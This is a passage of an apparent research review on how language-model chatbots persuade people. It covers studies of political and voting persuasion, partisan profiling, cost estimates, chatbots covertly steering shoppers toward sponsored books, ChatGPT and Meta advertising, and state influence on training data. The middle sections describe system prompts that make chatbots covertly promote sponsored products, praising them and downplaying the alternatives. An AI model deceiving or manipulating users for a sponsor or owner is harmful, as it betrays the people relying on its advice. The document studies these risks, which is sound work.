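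The most worrying result was for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta that is small enough to run on a laptop. When the reward model was used to select its replies, its persuasive effect rose from about six points to about nine, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. But the system they tested partly depended on OpenAI, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o that they had trained through the company's service. An operator could train an open model as the reward model instead, but would still need tens of thousands of conversations with people who had reported their opinions before and after.

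Prompting required far fewer resources. The researchers compared eight instructions, including a basic one that told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, did worse than the basic instruction, and so did deep canvassing, which draws out people's views at length before arguing. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.

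### More claims and more errors

The models often got these facts wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With the other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. That is roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two. Selecting replies with the reward model also slightly reduced the accuracy of the open models.

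A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims, because there were too many for people to check. Its ratings closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages, so the overall pattern is probably right even if many individual ratings are wrong.

The models' persuasiveness does not seem to have come from false claims. In one test, the researchers told a larger Llama model to make information up, and it was no more persuasive. This is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggested another explanation in *How do AI models persuade?*, which is that a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones.

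The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction, post-training and use of personal data. It was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

### How long the change lasted

One month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a shift of nine points would have shrunk to between three and four. That is still substantial for a nine-minute conversation, and a campaign could hold its conversations in the last days before a vote, so that little of the effect would fade before people voted.

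Average effects also hide large differences between people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked participants for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. Of 84 people, 44 barely moved, ending about four points closer to the model's position on a 100-point scale. The other 40 moved sharply at the start, then drifted part of the way back, ending about 44 points closer. The sample was small, but the result suggests that when a study reports an average shift of ten points, very few participants may have shifted by about that much.

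### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

Opinions about policies may be easier to change than a choice between well-known candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether talking to a language model could change that choice. They ran experiments around the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian parliamentary election and the 2025 Polish presidential election. In each country, they randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two main candidates, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

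In the American experiment, 2,306 people first reported how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The model was told to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the person's views. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reported that people who already supported the chatbot's candidate became slightly more committed, while those who had opposed that candidate moved further in the candidate's favour. The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States, according to Scientific American. One plausible reason is that most Americans had little left to learn about Trump by late 2024.

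These results support the Levers study's findings that factual argument was effective and that the models' factual claims were unreliable. In the accompanying commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that because models' knowledge varies by subject, they can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when instructed to be truthful. But the two studies are not fully independent, since the psychologist David Rand was a senior author of both.

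Nature Asia (2025) noted that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This could have made them more guarded than ordinary chatbot users, or more willing to listen. The experiments also measured only what participants said about the candidates, not how they voted.

### Newer models against real campaign advertisements

Lin and colleagues compared their chatbots with political advertisements only indirectly, using effects from earlier studies with different participants. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) had compared the two directly, randomly assigning Americans to watch a real campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds or to talk to Claude 3.7 Sonnet about immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the advertisements.

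Newer models were more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people. In August 2025, four of the models argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. These conversations raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, while an advertisement for it raised the share by 13.5.

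The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers used their 2025 result instead and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. On that basis, the chatbots gained 13.6 points and the advertisement 5.9.

Chatbots writing more, as well as better models, may help explain the change since 2025. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words per conversation in the August experiment, compared with 281 in the earlier one. An advertisement of less than a minute gets much less of a person's attention than either conversation. The result therefore compares two formats as well as AI and human persuasion, though this hardly matters for a campaign that can get people to talk.

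### Why companies' models differ

A second experiment, in November 2025, compared four models arguing each side of both issues. The figures are percentage-point increases in the share of people who took the chatbot's side.

| Model | Overall | Told only to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
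| Gemini 3 (Google) | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The overall figures are imprecise because the effects varied a lot between issues and sides. The difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring models is more reliable. On the minimum wage alone, Claude gained 16.7 points and Grok 10.7, each with a standard error of 1.4, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The order of GPT-5 and Gemini could easily be due to chance.

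Refusals do not explain the ranking, because the models agreed to argue for the assigned position in all but one conversation. The instruction mattered a great deal. GPT-5 was the most persuasive model in the table when told only to persuade, but nearly the least persuasive when told to use information. The same information instruction had worked best in the Levers study, so that finding may not hold for every newer model.

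Companies also post-train their models differently, and the resulting style could affect how persuasive they are. The researchers had one OpenAI model propose ten persuasive strategies from sample conversations and another rate all 4,790 conversations for each strategy. People's views shifted more when the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as signing a petition or calling a representative, and less when it rebutted them or hedged. Citing sources and numbers made almost no difference. GPT-5 suggested actions exceptionally often when instructed only to persuade.

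This explanation of GPT-5's results is plausible, but the ratings show only which strategies and opinion changes occurred together. A chatbot may suggest signing a petition because the person has already started to agree, or argue back because the person hasn't. Testing the explanation would require assigning the strategies at random.

### Does personal targeting work?

The public began to fear microtargeting after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to have used it in the 2016 Brexit referendum and American presidential election. Language models seem to make microtargeting far more practical, because they can write a different message for every voter. Most of the large experiments so far suggest that tailoring messages in this way makes them little more persuasive.

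The Levers study tested three methods of personalising messages. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial rating and reasons. The other two combined these with facts such as age, education and party, and used them to train either the chatbot or the reward model. Across the three methods, personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point.

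Earlier studies of written messages had similar results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 data about each reader and had it write a message for that person on the spot. The messages were persuasive, but not significantly more so than generic ones. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for customised messages.

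Some studies have found larger effects from tailoring. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) reported that messages matched to readers' psychological traits were more influential than unmatched ones, in consumer marketing as well as politics. In the debating experiment in *On the conversational persuasiveness of large language models* (Salvi et al., 2024), GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had personal information about its opponent. Tailoring may therefore matter more for some subjects and formats than others. But for British political issues, the Levers estimate deserves the most weight because its sample was so large.

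A chatbot can also tailor its argument during a conversation without any prior data about the person. Someone who opposes a housing plan because of traffic will usually mention traffic, and the chatbot can respond to that. The 0.43 points measure the gain from knowing about the person beforehand, which may be small because the person soon reveals what matters to them. The constituency profiles in the Malaysian operation were much cruder than the data in these experiments, so there is little reason to expect a larger effect from them.

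Targeting also involves choosing whom to address, and this may help a campaign more than changing the message. In the Levers study, conversations moved initial opponents by an average of 15.2 points and all participants by 9.4, partly because opponents had more room to move. If half of people barely move, as Moore and colleagues found, a campaign that could identify the other half in advance would avoid a lot of wasted effort, but none of these experiments shows that a campaign could do so.

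### Inferring politics from ordinary conversation

A campaign can guess which party people support even if they never discuss politics. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B posts by 3,511 users of Debate.org, a debating site, and about 2,000 users of Reddit. The models guessed whether each writer was a Republican or a Democrat and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For each user, the most successful method took the majority guess among the posts on which the model was most confident.

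The researchers scored the guesses with F1, a measure that penalises both missing members of a group and wrongly assigning people to it. Random guessing would score about 0.5 and perfect guessing 1. From posts outside the politics category, GPT-4o scored 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit. Political posts raised these scores only to 0.75 and 0.83. Posts about religion, economics and science were more revealing than posts about sport, music and fashion. Some of the useful words were cultural references, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla.

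These scores probably overstate how well the method would work on the general public. Every user in the test belonged to one of two roughly equal camps, and the researchers had chosen Reddit users whose comments were popular in a partisan community. Many voters are moderate, undecided or uninterested in politics.

A model can sort people by party from casual remarks, but in the persuasion experiments, knowing their party barely helped it persuade them. This suggests that profiling is a greater danger to privacy than to voters' judgement. A campaign could still use the sorting to decide whom to contact or leave alone, and a government could use it to find its opponents.

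### The cost per persuaded voter

An experiment delivers its participants to the chatbot, whereas a campaign has to find them. A simple way to include this expense is

*cost per persuaded voter* = *cost per person reached* / *share of those people persuaded*.

Chen and colleagues made this calculation in 2025. In an earlier experiment with 5,198 Americans, they found that a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for the immigrant tuition policy by about 13 percentage points. About five points remained a month later, so they assumed that a conversation persuades 5% of people.

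Running the model cost about $0.05 per conversation. If people were already talking to the chatbot, the cost per persuaded voter would be $0.05 / 0.05, or $1. But the researchers had to recruit people first, and spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. 55 people wrote at least one message, so recruitment cost $3.63 per person. Adding the cost of the model brings this to $3.68, and the cost per persuaded voter to $3.68 / 0.05, or about $74. In this example, recruitment accounts for almost 99% of the cost.

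| Method | Cost per person reached | Share persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that people already use (hypothetical) | $0.05 | 5% | $1 |
| Chatbot, recruiting through Prolific | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |

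The table makes chatbots look cheaper than advertising, but this depends on discounting the advertisement's effect and not the chatbot's. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in real life, where people pay less attention. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, which reduced the advertisement's effect from 5% to 0.05%. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect, although they acknowledged that people recruited through Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta.

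If *d* is the share of the advertisement's effect that survives, its cost per persuaded voter is

$0.05 / (0.05 × *d*) = $1 / *d*.

If 1% of the advertisement's effect survives, its cost is $100. At the median answer of 14%, the cost is about $7, far below that of any of the three chatbot campaigns. The advertisement is the cheapest of the four whenever more than about 2% of its effect survives. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that a campaign would save money by recruiting people to talk to a chatbot.

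More persuasive models would make the chatbot cheaper to use. In the 2026 benchmark, the immediate effect on the tuition question was about one and a half times as large. If the same fraction of that effect lasted, the share persuaded would rise from 5% to 7.5%, and the cost of the unpaid Meta campaign would fall from $74 to about $49. The $7 advertisement would still be much cheaper.

Recruitment also limits the size of a campaign. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so even conversations with all of them would persuade only about 5,500.

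AISI wrote in December 2025 that there was little evidence that anyone was using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale, and that it was unclear whether people would have these long conversations outside a survey. The MEK operators avoided the recruitment problem by impersonating an activist, but reached only his contacts. A provider has a much larger audience and could change what its chatbot argues without paying to recruit anyone, so its cost per persuaded voter could be closer to $1 than to $74.

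## Steering what consumers buy

A provider could profit from its existing audience most directly through shopping, because people already ask chatbots what to buy and sellers will pay to influence the answer. Shopping experiments also give researchers a firmer measure of influence than a rating on a 100-point scale, because participants have to pick a product.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how far a chatbot can steer what people buy. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The books cost $7.40 on average and at most $10, and participants expected to receive the one they chose. Most did not know that one book in five was sponsored. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so they should have been no better or worse than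 the others.

### One bookshop in five versions

About 400 people used each version of the shop. In the search version, they typed a query and got ten results per page, with two sponsored books at the top. The other four versions had a chatbot, which ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, the search returned five books, one of them sponsored.

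With chat placement, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described all five books neutrally. With active persuasion, it also had instructions to talk people into choosing sponsored books. The labelled version kept those instructions, but warned people that the chatbot would promote some products and marked each of these "Sponsored". The covert version instructed the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

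| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Sponsored choices per 1,000 shoppers | Reported noticing any bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 224 | 11.7% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 268 | 10.7% |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 612 | 22.3% |
| Active persuasion, labelled | 55.5% | 555 | 39.9% |
| Active persuasion, covert | 40.7% | 407 | 14.6% |

If shoppers had chosen at random, 200 in 1,000 would have picked a sponsored book. Search placement added only 24, which could be chance. The difference between search and chat placement could also be chance, so talking to a chatbot did little by itself.

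Salvi and colleagues emphasise that the rate under active persuasion was nearly three times the rate for search. Chat placement is a better comparison, because it used the same interface as active persuasion and differed only in the chatbot's instructions. The difference in instructions changed the choices of about 344 in every 1,000 shoppers.

This effect is much larger than the one in the political experiments, probably because participants had less reason to resist. Someone choosing between five unfamiliar novels has no settled opinion to defend and loses little by taking advice. The five models also performed similarly, whereas Claude clearly beat Grok at political persuasion. But only about 80 people used each model in each version, so the experiments could have missed moderate differences between them.

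### Praise for one book, faint praise for the rest

To find out how the chatbots steered readers toward sponsored books, the researchers had three newer models check each book description for 11 tactics, and counted a tactic only when all three found it. Under active persuasion, superlatives or emotional language appeared 96 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. The chatbots also linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 percentage points more often, and wrote 67 more words about them on average.

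The other books got caveats 55 percentage points more often and flat, minimal descriptions 42 percentage points more often. If a reader asks for a slow family saga, the chatbot might spend a paragraph on how a sponsored thriller captures family tensions, then mention an actual saga in one line and add that some readers find it hard to finish.

These two ways of playing down the alternatives were the tactics most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book. But the study did not assign the tactics at random, so a chatbot may have used them more with people already leaning towards the sponsored book. If the association is causal, a regulator who checked only the claims about advertised products would miss much of the steering.

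Demonstrably false praise was rare, appearing only about 3 percentage points more often for sponsored books. Praise that nobody could verify from the catalogue, such as a vague claim about a book's cultural importance, was much more common, appearing 43 points more often for sponsored books. As with the Kenyan posts, the conversation would have been dishonest even if every statement had been accurate, because most participants did not know that the chatbot was working for a sponsor.

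The chatbots used less analytical language for sponsored books than for the others. In the Levers study, by contrast, facts and evidence were the most persuasive. Selling someone a novel may take different methods from changing their mind about housing policy.

### What the labels did

The label and warning reduced sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the change was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the label may have helped moderately or not at all. The labelled and unlabelled versions also ran about two weeks apart, with different groups of participants. Still, the experiments show that most of the chatbot's influence remained when the label was present. In some conversations, the chatbot presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

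Participants who said they had noticed bias then named the books they thought the shop had favoured. The researchers scored each person by the share of those books that were sponsored, and gave zero to anyone who had noticed no bias. The average score was 2.9% with search placement, 3.6% with chat placement, 17.9% with active persuasion, 35.1% with labels and 9.5% in the covert version.

The low scores mostly came from people who noticed nothing. Under active persuasion, those who noticed bias were right about 80% of the books they named. The score for the labelled version probably understates how many people saw the labels, because some may not have considered an openly labelled promotion biased.

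Covert persuasion is the most worrying version for consumers. Compared with chat placement, it produced about 139 more sponsored choices per 1,000 shoppers, but only about 39 more people reported any bias. The covert chatbot made about 205 fewer sponsored sales per 1,000 shoppers than the open one, but a company that feared complaints might still prefer it.

### A book or a dollar

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and let them decide again.

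| Version of the shop | Kept the book at first | Kept it after learning of the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Active persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Active persuasion, labelled | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Active persuasion, covert | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction, because people who faced persuasion kept their books at least as often as the others. This is evidence against the idea that people felt pushed into books they disliked. But in every version, most people preferred a dollar to a book that would have cost them several dollars. This suggests that few cared much about their choice, which would also have made them easier to steer.

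Under active persuasion, 376 shoppers in 1,000 would keep the book at first, and 324 would still keep it after learning about the sponsorship. About one in six of those who had kept it switched to the dollar. Some may have decided the book suited them less than they had thought, and others may have been annoyed at the deception. This gives companies a reason to be careful, because customers who find out may turn against the product as well as the chatbot.

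Because of a logistical problem, the researchers paid people the price of the book instead of sending it. They learned of the problem only after collecting the data, so it could not have affected anyone's choice.

### Paying more for a T-shirt

A chatbot can change what people spend even without a paying sponsor. Zac and Gal describe a laboratory experiment in the University of Chicago's online publication ProMarket. In it, 265 people each had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they didn't spend.

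One group used ordinary online search. The others got help from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive products within the budget. Chatbot users spent more than those who searched. The increase was largest with the customised version, at just over €1 on average, or about 7% of the budget.

The extra money did not seem to buy better clothes, since the products' Amazon ratings were about the same in every group. Ratings are a crude measure of quality, though, because buyers may expect less of a cheap shirt and rate it more generously. With roughly 66 people in each of four groups, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a slight improvement.

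Zac and Gal attribute the higher spending partly to the products people were shown. Amazon's search tends to favour items that sell well, while the chatbots favoured established brands, which often charge more for the brand name. In larger simulations, a few of these brands took most of the top recommendations. This could hurt a new company with a good, cheap product even if none of its competitors paid for placement.

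The customised version also used slightly more positive and emotional language. It suggested to one shopper that spending a little more on a black T-shirt might save money in the long run.

The chatbot users reported less trust and more difficulty than the people who used search, yet they spent more. This is a reason not to measure a chatbot's influence by asking people how much they trust it. Zac and Gal also found that a neutral language model could detect the manipulative wording with moderate accuracy, which suggests a possible remedy.

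### Advertisements written by models

A company can also use a language model to write ordinary advertisements. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a first study in which 400 people compared advertisements that models and human experts had written for particular personality types. They preferred the model's version 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie.

The second study, with 800 people, used four general ways of persuading instead of personality, such as citing an authority or saying that many others had chosen the product. The model's advertisements won 59.1% of the comparisons. They did best when they appealed to authority (63.0%) or popularity (62.5%). When people recognised that a model had made an advertisement, their preference for it was 21.2 percentage points lower.

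People chose between two advertisements without deciding whether to buy anything, so these figures are weak evidence about sales. The low cost of making the advertisements may matter more. Fraudsters and small shops that could never have hired an agency can now get competent advertisements for almost nothing.

### From experiments to real shops

Steering may have been easier in this bookshop than in a real one because the products were cheap, each person shopped only once, and the researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. Someone buying a laptop has more to lose and can read independent reviews. Customers who used the same chatbot for months might come to trust it more, or less if its recommendations disappointed them. The researchers also assigned sponsorship at random, whereas a real advertiser might persuade more people by promoting each book to the readers most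 likely to want it.

The largest effect came from models that the researchers had told to persuade. This result shows what a provider or shop could do with a few hidden lines of instructions, but it is not an estimate of what shopping chatbots do now.

Sales data from real shops suggest a smaller effect. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* analyses 973 shopping sites from August 2024 to July 2025, before ChatGPT carried advertising. People who followed ChatGPT's unpaid links made more than 50,000 purchases, while people who arrived in other ways made about 164 million. A year after the links first appeared, they brought less than 0.2% of the sites' traffic. Visitors from unpaid search results were 13% more likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT, though the gap disappeared in several of the study's checks.

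These figures credit each purchase to the last link the customer clicked. If someone asked ChatGPT which espresso machine to buy and then went to a shop through Google, the purchase was credited to Google. The data may therefore miss much of a chatbot's influence.

Paid links do not look very effective so far either. A ChatGPT advertisement would have to cost about $0.26 per click to match Google's return, but one advertiser's account had paid $1.72, according to *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026). Other accounts may have paid much less.

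### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's chief executive once called advertising a last resort, but in January 2026 the company announced plans to put advertisements in ChatGPT, as Microsoft had already done in Copilot. OpenAI began testing them in the United States on February 9. It started with selected brands that each had to commit at least $200,000, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026).

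The business grew quickly. In August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported annualized advertising revenue of $1 billion. By October 21, the system was available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

Under OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), labelled advertisements appear at the bottom of answers, separate from the text. Adults on the free tier and on Go, the cheapest subscription, can see advertisements, while more expensive subscriptions have none. Free users can opt out in exchange for fewer daily messages.

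OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the company matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the advertisements they have interacted with. Someone asking for recipes might see an advertisement for a meal kit. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and not the conversations or personal details. Users can switch off personalisation and delete their advertising data.

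This is behavioural targeting, because the conversation affects which advertisement appears. It differs from the steering in the bookshop because the advertisement is not supposed to affect the answer. Of the five versions that Salvi and colleagues tested, chat placement is the closest to ChatGPT's format, and it had little effect on what people chose. ChatGPT's should have even less, because the paid product appears below the recommendations rather than among them.

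A later ad format could persuade users more actively. In January, OpenAI suggested that users might soon be able to ask an advertisement questions before deciding whether to buy. Someone who does this would be talking to a seller, and a label above the conversation may not protect them much.

### Checking OpenAI's rules from outside

Researchers have tested some of these rules without OpenAI's help. In an audit published on August 5, 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa used 91 simulated accounts to hold more than 127,000 conversations with ChatGPT. They collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The advertisements were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI had promised.

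Accounts representing people in poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get advertisements. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds by 0.98, so the odds for a neighbourhood $50,000 richer would be about 64% lower (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The audit could not establish why. Advertisers may have aimed at poorer areas, or the simulated users may have talked about different things. The audit found no significant difference by race, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

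The search-marketing company SE Ranking tested 50,000 prompts in 20 categories, according to *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026). SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* puts the share of commercial queries with ads at 25.94%, close to the 29.45% for Google's AI Mode. The audit had found only about one ad per 35 conversations, and the different mix of questions probably accounts for much of the gap.

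SE Ranking also found advertisements on 28.69% of its health care prompts, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode, and on some news and politics prompts. OpenAI had said that during its test, advertisements would not be eligible to appear near sensitive topics such as health and politics. The figures suggest that users can't rely on this rule as they would probably understand it, but they don't prove that OpenAI broke it. A question about the price of toothbrushes might count as health care, and the rule may have changed after the test.

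In 96.37% of cases, ChatGPT did not cite the advertiser as a source in its answer. This is only weak evidence for OpenAI's claim that advertising doesn't influence answers, since an answer can favour a product without citing its maker. A stronger test would be to ask ChatGPT the same questions many times before and after a company starts to advertise, and compare how often it recommends the company.

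Keeping an advertisement from influencing an answer may also require keeping it out of the text that the model reads. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports on a test of 12 models with 33 medical cases written by doctors. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%, without any instruction to favour it. The test shows that labelling an advertisement does not prevent it from influencing a model that can read it, but it does not show that ChatGPT's advertisements influence its answers.

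Software agents that shop for people could face the same problem. Some advertising already reaches agents through MCP servers, the programs that connect them to outside tools and data. *Ads for Agents* (2026) is an attempt to measure this advertising. A person who delegates the whole purchase may never see the advertisement the agent read.

### Meta's use of chats

Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's text and voice conversations with its AI to personalise posts and advertisements on services such as Facebook and Instagram, a change it announced that October. Someone who chats about hiking, for example, might later see an advertisement for boots.

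Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects to select advertisements. It initially excluded users in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea from chat-based ad targeting. Users elsewhere could adjust their advertising preferences but could not opt out while still using the AI.

The main concern is privacy. Meta already had a lot of data on what its users liked and clicked on, but a chat can also reveal why someone wants a product, what they can afford and what worries them. Excluding sensitive subjects offers limited protection, because someone who asks for cheap meals after losing a job is asking about cooking but also revealing that they are short of money.

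Meta uses people's chatbot conversations to decide which advertisements to show them later. The experiments provide little evidence of how much this improves an advertisement's effect, because Salvi and colleagues tested a chatbot that argued for a product during the conversation itself. In the political experiments, choosing who sees a message looked more promising than tailoring the message, and Meta's system chooses who sees each advertisement.

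### Prices set from personal data

A company that knows a lot about a customer can also adjust the price that customer pays. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began studying this in July 2024, when it ordered eight companies to explain the pricing products and services they sold. The companies included Mastercard, the consultancies Accenture and McKinsey, and makers of pricing software.

The FTC published its first findings in January 2025. The companies whose documents it had examined worked with at least 250 clients, from grocery stores to clothing retailers. The companies' tools could use a person's location, demographic group, browsing history, mouse movements and the items left in an online basket.

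The FTC gave hypothetical examples, partly because it had to keep the companies' information confidential. In one, a retailer identifies a shopper as a new parent and shows more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. This changes which products the shopper sees, not their prices. The effect on spending could be similar to that of the chatbots in Zac and Gal's experiment, which also drew attention to more expensive goods.

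The findings are good evidence that firms sold such tools and that retailers bought them. They do not show how many customers paid more as a result, or how much more they paid. Some may have paid less, because the same data can identify people who will buy only with a discount. The study did not cover chatbots, and neither OpenAI's advertising rules nor Meta's announcement involves charging different people different prices.

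A chatbot could make personalised pricing more precise. A shopper might tell it about an urgent deadline or a $400 budget, which a seller could only guess from browsing history. Consumer and pricing law partly determines whether the seller may use this information, but shoppers can also avoid the problem by asking for the options first and keeping their budget private.

### What shoppers gain and what they risk

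A chatbot can save shoppers a lot of work. In Swissinfo's *How AI chatbots can make you buy almost anything*, Felix Schakols, a marketing researcher at the University of St Gallen, gives the example of insurance, where comparing policies means reading pages of clauses and exclusions that a model can get through quickly. The data from the 973 shopping sites partly support him, since ChatGPT's links led to more sales where products were complex. People in the book experiments also rated the chatbot versions higher than search, although they were no more confident that their book suited them.

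These savings depend on the advice being correct. When a Swiss consumer foundation asked ChatGPT and Claude which laptop to buy, the chatbots gave very different answers and sometimes recommended laptops that did not exist.

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it helps pay for free access, which benefits people who can't afford a subscription. But revenue of $1 billion a year, spread over more than a billion weekly users, is still only about $1 per person. Advertising would have to grow a great deal to support a free service on its own, and that need for growth is a reason to worry about what OpenAI might allow later.

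OpenAI also says that advertising helps small businesses compete. This is plausible, since Zac and Gal found that unpaid recommendations favour established brands, and an unknown company can at least pay to appear below the answer. But established brands can buy the same space and usually have more to spend.

Critics mainly worry about the provider's incentives. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, argues that even with perfect ad labels, a developer still serves its main source of revenue, and that quality can decline until users start to leave. Advertising is not yet the main source of revenue for OpenAI, which also sells subscriptions and business services. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that users cannot check whether a company has subtly adjusted the answers to favour a product.

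The book experiments illustrate this second concern. A system prompt can make a neutral assistant promote products, and most people in the active persuasion version did not notice. Francesco Salvi told Swissinfo that it was hard to trust a chatbot unless advertising was structurally separated from answers and outside auditors could inspect the model. Separation could mean that the system choosing the advertisement never passes the advertiser's name or payment to the model that writes the answer. An auditor would need access to the prompts and logs to confirm this.

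Some providers may compete by refusing advertising. Anthropic ran a campaign around the 2026 Super Bowl promising that Claude would stay ad-free. Such a promise is easy to check for visible advertisements, but much harder to check if a business builds its own shopping assistant on Claude and writes the system prompt.

In the meantime, shoppers can ask chatbots to present products in a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested 12 models instructed to steer users gently towards sponsored products, and found that this short request was enough to counter the sponsored recommendations. A table gives every product the same space, which makes it harder to praise one and neglect the others. It would not reveal a cheaper product that the chatbot had left out.

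## State and owner control over what a chatbot says

A few hidden lines in a system prompt made a shopping assistant promote sponsored books, and a chatbot's owner can shape its answers to political questions in the same way. A government that can't change the system prompt can still influence the text that developers use to train the model, or the web pages that the chatbot reads before it answers.

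Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Crimea is part of Russia. If most pages about Crimea in the user's language call it Russian, training will tend to make the model do so too. In a step called retrieval, many chatbots also search the web and copy passages from a few pages into the model's input, and the model relies heavily on them. The owner may also have written a system prompt that prescribes a position, or used post-training to reward answers that avoid the subject.

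A new article can affect a chatbot's answers through retrieval within hours, but it can't affect them through training until a developer trains or updates a model. The chatbot's owner can change the system prompt for every user within minutes.

### Chinese state media in training data

In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues tracked Chinese state media content from web archives into models' answers. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They compared these with about 189 million Chinese-language pages in CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

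To find copies, they looked for shared sequences of five words. If one document has *m* different sequences, another has *n*, and they share *s* of them, the similarity score is roughly

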